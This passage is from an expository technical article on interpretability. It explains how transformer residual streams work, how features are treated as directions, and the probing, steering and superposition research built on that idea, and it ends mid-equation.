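# Features as directions in a language model's residual stream

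## The residual stream and what it means for a feature to be a direction

A feature is a property of a text, or of a language model's own computation, whose value researchers try to find in the model's intermediate numbers. Examples are "this passage is in French" and "this word is a plural noun". The numbers are arranged in long lists called vectors. Many researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those vectors. Under this assumption, the further a vector extends in the French direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

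It is hard to define precisely what it means for a feature to be a direction, partly because a model produces thousands of vectors for a single text, and the direction that represents French in one of them may not represent it in another.

### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, called the embedding, in a table learned in training. This vector has d_model coordinates, a number that ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model then keeps one running vector for each token's position in the text and changes it only by adding other vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector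 the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the parts of the model pass information to each other through it.

Two kinds of component do the adding. A layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron"), and a model stacks many layers. Write $x_i^l$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$, and $m_i^l$ for its value halfway through the layer, between attention and MLP. Then

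$$x_i^0 = \text{the embedding of token } i$$

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(N(x_1^{l-1}), \dots, N(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(N(m_i^l)\big)$$

$N$ is layer normalisation. The standard form subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. A model that applies $N$ at the entrance of each sublayer is called "pre-norm". Early transformers normalised at the exit instead, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that modern ones consistently normalise at the entrance, and that some, including Llama 2, don't subtract the mean. $N$ applies only to the copy of the running vector that enters the sublayer, and leaves the running vector itself unchanged. Many papers omit $N$ from their equations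 because, for a fixed input, it amounts to a linear map plus a constant, which neighbouring weights can absorb. This is reasonable for one input at a time, but the number $N$ divides by differs between inputs.

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At position $i$, each head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, multiplies the normalised vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

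$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, N(x_j^{l-1})\, W$$

The attention sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The MLP takes only the vector at its own position as input. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies the new vector by a second matrix.

So attention is the only way information moves between token positions, and because of the condition $j \le i$ it moves only from earlier positions to later ones. In the phrase "the bank by the river", no vector at "bank", at any layer, can depend on the later word "river", but the vectors at "river" can combine information from both words. In "the river bank", the vectors at "bank" can combine them because "river" comes first.

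After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score is a dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) between the normalised vector and the matrix's column for that token:

$$\mathrm{score}_i(v) = c_v \cdot N(x_i^L)$$

A last function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

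The vectors that arise along the way form a grid, with layers as rows and token positions as columns. For a two-layer model and a three-token text, with the vectors that each cell can draw on:

| | 1: "The" | 2: "river" | 3: "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| after layer 2 | $x_1^2$, from $x_1^1$ | $x_2^2$, from $x_1^1, x_2^1$ | $x_3^2$, from $x_1^1, x_2^1, x_3^1$ |
| after layer 1 | $x_1^1$, from $x_1^0$ | $x_2^1$, from $x_1^0, x_2^0$ | $x_3^1$, from $x_1^0, x_2^0, x_3^0$ |
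| embedding | $x_1^0$ | $x_2^0$ | $x_3^0$ |

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 97,000 residual-stream vectors, and nearly twice that with the halfway points. A researcher has to specify which vector an experiment used by giving its location, which consists of the layer, the point within the layer and the token position. The value of the vector at that location for a particular input is an activation.

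### Reading, adding and removing a direction

A toy model with d_model = 2 might add the vector $r = (3, 4)$ to the activation at some location whenever the text is in French. We call $r$ the feature's representation vector.

The vector $r$ has a length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and a signed direction, given by the unit vector $u = r/5 = (0.6, 0.8)$; $-u$ points the opposite way. It also determines an unsigned line through the origin, which is the one-dimensional subspace of all multiples of $u$. In practice, "direction" can mean any of these three, which causes trouble because the operations below do not all depend on the same one.

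Now take an activation $h = (7, 1)$.

To read the feature, take the dot product with $u$:

$$u \cdot h = 0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5$$

This number is how far $h$ extends along $u$. The part of $h$ that lies along $u$, called its projection, is $5u = (3, 4)$. The remainder, $(4, -3)$, is perpendicular to $u$, so its dot product with $u$ is zero.

We add the feature, or steer, by adding $u$ times a chosen coefficient to $h$. With a coefficient of 10, $h$ becomes $(7, 1) + (6, 8) = (13, 9)$, and the reading rises from 5 to 15. With a coefficient of $-10$, $h$ becomes $(1, -7)$, and the reading falls to $-5$.

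To remove it, subtract the projection:

$$h - (u \cdot h)\,u = (7, 1) - (3, 4) = (4, -3)$$

Directional ablation removes each activation's entire component along a direction, so unlike steering, it changes different activations by different amounts.

Replacing $u$ with $-u$ flips the sign of the reading and reverses the direction of steering, but it doesn't change the result of ablation, which depends only on the line that $u$ spans. Length matters as well. If $r$ isn't scaled to length one, the reading is $r \cdot h = 25$ instead of 5, and adding $r$ once raises that reading by $\lVert r \rVert^2$, which is another 25. Comparing steering coefficients from two experiments therefore requires knowing the lengths of the vectors they multiply.

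In a real model, a reading of zero doesn't necessarily mean "no French", although it has so far. Suppose that activations on English text have an average reading of 2 along $u$, for reasons unrelated to French, and activations on French text have an average of 5. Zero is then an unusual value for either language. A classifier needs an offset $b$. With $b = -3.5$, the rule "$u \cdot h + b > 0$" puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. Ablating by setting the reading to zero overshoots the English average. A gentler version sets the reading to 2, which turns $(7, 1)$ into $(5.2, -1.4)$.

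The best vector for reading a feature may not point the same way as the vector the model adds to represent it. Suppose the toy model has a second feature, formal style, with representation vector $s = (1, 0)$. A French text with four units of formality gives $h = r + 4s = (7, 4)$. Reading along $u$ now returns 7.4, whereas a text with the same amount of French and no formality returns 5. The vector $w = (0, 0.25)$ satisfies $w \cdot r = 1$ and $w \cdot s = 0$, so it returns 1 for both texts, but it is not parallel to $r$. A vector used for reading is called a probe vector, and "the French direction" might mean the direction of the probe vector $w$ or of the representation vector $r$. A researcher who trains a classifier on labelled activations gets something like $w$.

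### From word vectors to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found regular offsets between the word vectors that recurrent language models had learned. The offset from "king" to "queen" was close to the offset from "man" to "woman", which suggests that one vector represents the change from male to female in both pairs. As a result, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

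How regular these word vectors looked depended on which word relations the test contained. The usual test poses an analogy, "a is to b as c is to what?", computes the vector for b minus the vector for a plus the vector for c, and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly got 75% of such questions right on one test but under 30% on a larger one, the 2016 BATS benchmark.

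Word vectors of this kind also have no grid of layers and positions. Each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, much like the bottom row of a transformer before any layer has added to it. Applying the idea to the residual stream means working with vectors that change with context, layer and position.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general claim the form that most later work uses. They call a representation linear if each feature $f_i$ has its own vector $W_{f_i}$, and if the activation is the sum of those vectors, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

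$$h = x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots$$

Only this last step has to be linear. Working out whether a text is French may take any amount of nonlinear computation, but the claim is only about how the result is represented in the activation. The sum can have more terms than $h$ has coordinates, which is called superposition. The paper popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis" in machine learning, although psychologists had used the phrase in 1976 for a conjecture about a mental number line. Lee and colleagues counted new papers with the phrase on Google Scholar and found 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025.

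The equation does not define what counts as a feature, and Elhage and colleagues say that whether a representation is linear depends on this choice. They considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a model discovers that people have not. They wrote with the third in mind, which counts a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

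Later work uses the word "feature" in two senses, and the difference matters when comparing layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, apply it to a geometric structure in the activation space that both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour associated with it. Lee and colleagues apply it to the concept or relation in the input. If two layers have different vectors for French, these are two features in the first sense, more or less by definition, but two representations of one feature in the second, and we can measure whether they match. The second sense is more convenient here.

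### How strong a claim, and how to test it

"Networks represent features as directions" can mean at least two things, which Smith (2024) separated in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are represented as directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and pointed out that finding more linear features does little to establish the strong form. A method that looks for directions will find them, but its results don't show how many features it missed.

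Smith also separated the strong form from an assumption that often accompanies it, that each direction represents something a person could recognise on its own. A program that repeats a step keeps a counter of how many times it has done so. A network might use a direction for such a counter, and nobody could interpret that direction by looking at texts, because it describes the computation rather than the text.

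When Lee and colleagues restated the strong form, they dropped "the vast majority" and kept "all". This makes it much easier to refute, because one feature with a different shape is enough, and they cite several, such as days of the week arranged on a circle. Smith's original wording allows a few exceptions, but testing it requires some idea of how many features there are in total, and no such list exists. Read literally, the weak form is true if there is one solid example, and no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, which seems right but leaves open which settings those are.

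The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to stop asking about features in general. A claim becomes testable, they argue, once it names a model $M$, a location $l$, a feature $f$ and a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ on which to evaluate it. Specifying the feature means giving the correct value $y_f(x)$ for each input, a loss function $\ell_f$ that scores errors, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $h(x)$ for the activation at $l$, the feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ exist such that

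$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell_f\big(W h(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This means that a linear readout predicts the feature with an average error within the tolerance. For French, $y_f$ might be 1 for French passages and 0 for the rest. If the loss counts mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the claim is that some linear rule reaches 95% accuracy on this kind of text at this location. The claim is testable because there may be no such rule.

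Each item in the list matters. Two of the studies in Lee and colleagues' survey concern "gender", but one looks at pairs of nouns like "king" and "queen", and the other at bias in sentences about nurses. A direction that works for the first is little evidence about the second. Lee and colleagues also object to the common practice of citing evidence from one layer to justify a linear method at another, where nobody has tested the assumption.

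The definition is looser than the slogan in that $W$ may have several rows, so a feature can satisfy the definition without occupying a single direction. For example, the seven days of the week spaced around a circle would qualify as a seven-way classification, because a linear score for each day can pick out the right point on the circle.

All this concerns only whether one can decode the feature from the activation. Lee and colleagues have a separate clause for whether the model uses the feature. They count the representation as in use if a specified intervention on the activation, such as adding a vector, produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

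The toy model shows that a direction can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose that, ignoring normalisation, everything after the chosen location reads the activation only along $p = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $u$. The activation $(7, 1)$ gives $p \cdot h = 5$. Ablating the French direction changes the activation to $(4, -3)$, for which $p \cdot h$ is still 5. A probe along $u$ would read French from this model without error, but removing French from the activation would not change the output. Barez and colleagues require both properties to call something a feature. It seems more useful to treat them separately, because a single experiment often establishes only one of them.

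The location $l$ is one cell of the grid or a stated combination of cells, since some probes pool activations from several token positions. $W$ and $b$ are specific to that location, so French may satisfy the definition at layer 10 and again at layer 20 with two readouts that have nothing in common.

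## What the transformer's architecture implies about directions and subspaces

Anyone with a model's weights can work out some facts about its directions without running it. The weights show which part of the residual stream each attention head can use, and how strongly one component's output can affect another's input. The architecture also implies that the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, although some of them are unusual in trained models.

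### What a head can read and write

An attention head multiplies the vectors at the positions it draws on by a matrix $W$. This matrix has d_model rows and d_model columns, but it is the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W = W_V W_O$$

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has d_model = 768 and heads of dimension 64. Each head's $W_V$ is a 768 × 64 matrix, and its $W_O$ is 64 × 768. Vectors are rows here, so $N(x_j)W_V$ is a list of 64 numbers, called the head's "value" for position $j$. $W_O$ maps this list to a vector with 768 coordinates.

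Each of the 64 numbers in the value is the dot product of $N(x_j)$ with one column of $W_V$. A change to $N(x_j)$ that is perpendicular to all 64 columns does not change the value. So the value depends only on the part of $N(x_j)$ in the subspace those columns span, which has at most 64 dimensions. The head's output is a weighted sum of the 64 rows of $W_O$, so for any text it lies in the subspace those rows span, which also has at most 64 dimensions.

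A head computes its attention weights using two more thin matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The weight $a_{i,j}$ grows with the dot product of a "query", $N(x_i)W_Q$, and a "key", $N(x_j)W_K$. A head therefore has three read subspaces (for values, queries and keys) and one write subspace.

An attention head can read a feature along one direction and write it along another. In a toy example without normalisation, d_model is 2 and the head's dimension is 1. The single column of $W_V$ is the French direction from before, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the single row of $W_O$ is $(0, 1)$. If the head puts all its weight on a position whose activation is $(7, 1)$, the value is 5 and the head adds $(0, 5)$ to the stream at the position it writes to, where French is now a step along $(0, 1)$ instead of $u$. The architecture doesn't require $W_O$ to restore the original direction, so we should expect some concepts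 to have several vectors within one model.

Each hidden coordinate of an MLP is called a neuron. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector with one column of the first weight matrix and adds a multiple of one row of the second to the residual stream. A single neuron can write only along one line, but GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, four times d_model, so an MLP as a whole can usually read and write in any direction in the stream.

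All this output has to share 768 dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its 144 heads produce 9,216 dimensions of output, and its MLP neurons add another 36,864. Together that is 60 dimensions of output for each dimension of the stream. At most 12 heads, the number in one layer, could have full 64-dimensional write subspaces that are all perpendicular to one another. The other heads' subspaces must overlap with others or use fewer than 64 dimensions. Superposition is one way to handle the overlap.

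A vector stays in the residual stream until some component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that some components do this. Some MLP neurons have write vectors that point nearly opposite to their read vectors, so they may free up dimensions for later layers.

### Multiplying the weights of two components

Suppose an early head writes through $W_O^1$ and a later head reads its values through $W_V^2$. The product $W_O^1 W_V^2$ describes how the early head's output affects the later head's value, as if weights connected the two directly. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The product is zero if the early head's write subspace is perpendicular to the later head's read subspace.

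To reduce a product to one number, they use a composition score:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_1$ is the early head's full matrix $W_V W_O$. $W_2$ comes from the later head. It is $W_V W_O$ for studying what the head copies, and $W_Q W_K^\top$ or its transpose for studying which positions the head attends to.

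For heads of dimension 1, where $W_1$ writes along a direction $b$ and $W_2$ reads along a direction $c$, the score reduces to the absolute cosine of the angle between $b$ and $c$. It is 1 when the directions are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. For unrelated random matrices in 768 dimensions, the score is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

With 64 dimensions per head, the score can be low even when a write direction matches a read direction exactly. Suppose one of the 64 write directions coincides with one of the 64 read directions, every other pair is perpendicular, and all directions have equal strength. The numerator is then 1 and each norm in the denominator is 8, so the score is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half the value for random matrices.

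Elhage and colleagues traced one connection in full in a two-layer model without MLPs. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position's stream. A second-layer head, called an induction head, computes its keys from what the first head wrote. If a text contains "river bank" and later "river" again, the induction head at the second "river" finds the position whose previous token was "river", which is "bank", and raises the score of "bank" as the next token. A software bug distorted their published plot of composition scores, but the explanation has separate support because the heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens.

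The vector at "bank" now holds the token identities of both "bank" and "river", in different subspaces. "River" thus has one vector for "this token is river" and another for "the previous token was river", so a probe for one might not detect the other.

### Low-rank channels in GPT-2

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for connections of this kind in GPT-2 small. They began with a task that other researchers had already traced through the model. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A "duplicate token" head detects that John has appeared twice. "Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 use this signal to reduce the attention that a "mover" head in layer 9 gives to John. The mover head copies the name it attends to, so it copies "Mary".

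Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably get higher plain composition scores than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of 64 pieces that each read along one direction and write along one direction. For most of the inhibition heads, one or two pieces stood out. In one head, a single piece scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces.

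Deleting a single high-scoring piece from the weights generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four inhibition heads. The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's output with multiples of the piece's write vector. Large multiples of one sign turned the mover head away from whichever name came first, and multiples of the other sign turned it away from the second. The direction represents a name's place in the order rather than the name itself.

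In Merullo and colleagues' other task, each prompt lists $N$ objects and then repeats all but one in shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. With more than two objects, moving along one direction could make the mover head select the first or last object, but not reliably those in between. They then took the three strongest inhibition pieces, whose write vectors span a three-dimensional subspace, and set the heads' outputs to each point on a grid in that subspace. The subspace divided into regions, and in each region the mover head attended mostly to one place in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

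Setting the outputs to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's with four. These gains show that the three dimensions affect which object the model retrieves, and that crowding in them limits how many objects the model can tell apart. They don't show that GPT-2 could have found the answer by itself, because the intervention used the position of the right answer.

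The evidence for this method is narrow. It worked for connections through values and queries, but Merullo and colleagues found no such low-rank channel for keys. They also knew in advance which heads to examine. Many recent models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so they have no single fixed matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ to decompose.

Large virtual weights can also be useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer with 256 stream dimensions. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output score raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. At every size, some weights improve predictions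 and others worsen them. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats. Identifying that 70% required about 537 million tokens of text, because the weights alone show which connections are possible but not which ones the model uses.

### Why the coordinates should be arbitrary

Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R R^\top$ is the identity, and leave out normalisation for the moment. Replace every embedding $e$ with $eR$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the right, so that $W_O$ becomes $W_O R$. Multiply every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, by $R^\top$ on the left, so that $W_V$ becomes $R^\top W_V$.

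The stream now starts as $xR$ instead of $x$. A head's value is

$$(xR)(R^\top W_V) = x W_V$$

which is what it was before. The same holds for queries, keys and the inputs to MLP neurons. Every sublayer computes the same internal numbers and adds its old output multiplied by $R$, so the stream is still the old one multiplied by $R$. This continues up to the last layer, where the unembedding cancels $R$ and the token scores come out unchanged.

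The two models compute the same function in different coordinates, so researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and rotating the neurons would change the result.

RMSNorm, a common choice of normalisation in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This divisor depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't change it. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. That step does depend on the basis, but before rotating, we can absorb the scales into the matrices applied to the result.

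LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. In a pre-norm model, this subtraction happens before every read from the stream, so that component has no effect. We can remove it from the embeddings and from everything the sublayers write. LayerNorm is then equivalent to RMSNorm, apart from a constant shift that the next layer's biases can absorb, so the argument above applies.

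The same $R$ must apply at every layer and token position, because each sublayer adds its output to the vector already there. It therefore makes sense to compare a vector from layer 5 with one from layer 20 of the same model. Coordinate 300 in one model has no such connection to coordinate 300 in a separately trained model.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

In large trained models, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any others. This would be very unlikely if the basis were arbitrary, because a feature that points in a random direction spreads over all the coordinates and contributes about $1/\sqrt{\text{d\_model}}$ of its length to each.

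Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, and found 20 to 60 in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold and describes how often extreme values occur. Kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution, and should be about 3 for the coordinates of an activation if the basis is arbitrary. It was far higher in the trained model, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

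LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, because its standard form treats coordinates individually. The researchers trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single scale for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. Rounding error was another possible cause, because it depends on how a computer stores each coordinate. They rotated the trained model's weights as described above, and the loss hardly changed.

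They then trained models with rotations built in. In one model, a fixed random rotation separated the basis of the stream from the basis in which the sublayers computed. This model learned as well as the ordinary one. Its stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the same vectors had heavy tails once rotated into the sublayers' basis. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation. The outliers nearly vanished, and the loss was again no worse. So transformers don't need outlier coordinates, which seem to arise when all the layers train in one shared basis.

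This left Adam, the algorithm that most language models are trained with, as the most likely cause. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes doesn't change the direction of the step. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. For a gradient of $(3, 4)$, Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, the step is proportional to $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the old axes, so the choice of axes has changed the direction of the step.

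Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Later researchers trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed at the normal value throughout with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is responsible in small models, but SGD learns so slowly that nobody is likely to repeat the comparison at the scale of current ones.

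Outlier coordinates are consistent with the idea that features are directions, since a coordinate axis is a direction too, but they interfere with measurements. For example, activations might have 1,280 coordinates, of which five always equal 20 and the rest are randomly 1 or $-1$. The five contribute 2,000 of the squared length of 3,275, so two activations with nothing else in common have a cosine similarity of about 0.61. Subtracting the average activation would remove this similarity, but rotating the activations wouldn't, because rotations preserve angles.

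### Additive does not mean linear

Researchers often call the residual stream linear because every sublayer adds to it, and some take this as a reason to trust methods such as steering. Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is linear only in a sense that isn't useful.

A late activation is the sum of the embedding and all the earlier sublayer outputs at that position. Now add a vector $v$ after layer $q$. The later activation changes by

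$$x'^{\,l}_i - x^l_i = v + \sum_{\text{sublayers after } q} (\text{new output} - \text{old output})$$

Each term in the sum depends on $v$ through normalisation, attention and the MLPs, so doubling $v$ doesn't necessarily double the total. Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest. If "linear" only means that a network can be written as such a sum, then every network is linear.

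Normalisation alone breaks linearity. In the toy model, steering towards French by $(6, 8)$ changed $(7, 1)$ to $(13, 9)$. The dot product with $p = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to French, is 5 in both cases. But the next sublayer receives a normalised copy, divided by the root mean square of the coordinates. Adding French raises that root mean square from 5 to about 11.2, so the reading along $p$ falls by more than half, from 1 to about 0.45.

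The objection slightly overstates the similarity between networks with and without residual connections. With residual connections, $v$ itself remains as a term in the later activation unless other terms cancel it, whereas without them only its effects remain. Hewitt also argues that an MLP's output is not a linear combination of its neurons' write vectors, but his formula normalises that output, which a plain pre-norm model does not do.

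The token scores are linear in the normalised final vector. A head's output always lies in its write subspace, and with its attention weights held fixed it is linear in the normalised vectors it reads. These properties are exact, but they don't imply that a vector added in the middle of the network will have the same meaning in later layers, or that applying the unembedding to a middle layer (a technique known as the logit lens) gives a meaningful reading. Hewitt accepts that such methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easy to learn, and asks that researchers judge them by their results.

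### When the stream is no longer a single sum

Some recent models change the residual connection itself. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the running vector at each token position with $n$ parallel ones, typically four. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update for a sublayer $F$ as

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}} X_l + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^\top F(H^{\mathrm{pre}} X_l)$$

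$H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the $n$ streams into one vector for the sublayer to read, $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the sublayer's output over the streams, and $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams. All three depend partly on the input.

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek found that repeated mixing made training unstable. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the mixing matrices amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. Their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. With four streams, it adds 6.7% to training time. DeepSeek has since adopted it for a series of models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports.

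This change largely preserves directions. Suppose the streams contain a feature's vector $r$ in amounts $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Mixing replaces $a$ with $H^{\mathrm{res}} a$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. For example, with two streams, amounts $(1, 0)$ and a matrix with rows $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, the amounts become $(0.9, 0.1)$ after one layer and $(0.82, 0.18)$ after two. DeepSeek's constraint keeps the total amount constant.

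With several streams, the location of an activation becomes ambiguous. "The activation after layer 10" could mean one of the streams, all of them together, or the combination that the next sublayer reads. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, and tested whether the streams were interchangeable. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, although the contents of the two streams were similar by a standard measure.

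The choice of stream may matter less in other models. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites work by Alimaskina and colleagues, who found that the streams often barely mixed and that interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream.

Attention Residuals, a 2026 design by the Kimi Team, do away with the running sum. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the model stores the embedding and each sublayer's output separately, as $\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots$, and gives sublayer $l$ the input

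$$a_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i}\, \delta_i$$

The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to 1. They come from a learned query for each sublayer and differ from token to token. A variant that needs fewer resources keeps ordinary sums within blocks of sublayers and applies weights only to the blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a trained model that uses this variant with blocks of four transformer layers.

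In the full version, every sublayer receives its own mixture of the earlier outputs, and "the residual stream" is at most a name for the stored collection of outputs. A vector that one sublayer writes reaches later ones in the same direction but scaled by different amounts. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), the direction can change too, because separate groups of coordinates get separate weights. For example, if the two coordinates of $(3, 4)$ are in separate groups with weights 0.5 and 1, the vector arrives as $(1.5, 4)$, which points in a different direction.

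In an ordinary transformer, a steering vector added to the stream stays in the sum for all later layers. With full Attention Residuals, a vector added to $a_l$ affects what sublayer $l$ computes but is not itself carried forward. To make it last, a researcher would have to add it to one of the stored outputs, which can also change how much weight later sublayers give that output.

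## Theory: how many directions fit, and why concepts might become directions

A residual stream with 768 coordinates can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a model could represent only 768 features, which seems far too few for everything a text can be about. Superposition avoids this limit by letting directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, the error that other active features introduce into one feature's reading. How many features fit depends on how many are active at once and on how the model reads them.

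### A toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network on synthetic data whose features they knew in advance. Each input $x$ is a list of $m$ feature values. A value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a vector $h$ with only $d$ coordinates and then tries to recover it:

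$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Vectors are columns here, and the columns of $W$ are the features' representation vectors, $r_1, \dots, r_m$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each of them. A learned offset $b$ shifts each reading, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

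$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

How the network represented five features of different importance in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When all features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular vectors and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite vectors and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon.

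Opposite vectors work because of the ReLU. Suppose the vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and only the feature with vector $(1, 0)$ is active, with a value of 0.8. The readings are 0.8 and $-0.8$, and the ReLU turns $-0.8$ into zero, which is correct. If the other feature is also active, with a value of 0.5, then $h$ is $(0.3, 0)$ and the network recovers 0.3 and 0, both of which are wrong. At 80% sparsity, both features are active in 4% of inputs and exactly one is active in 32%, so the scheme usually works.

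In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature raises its neighbours' readings. A negative offset added before the ReLU can remove these positive errors, which the ReLU alone would leave. With vectors of squared length 1.45 and an offset of $-0.45$, a lone feature with value 1 would read as 1 and all the others as 0. The same feature with value 0.5 would read as only 0.28, so the offset also makes weaker features read too low.

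Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss of the linear version then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert r_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(r_j \cdot r_i)^2$$

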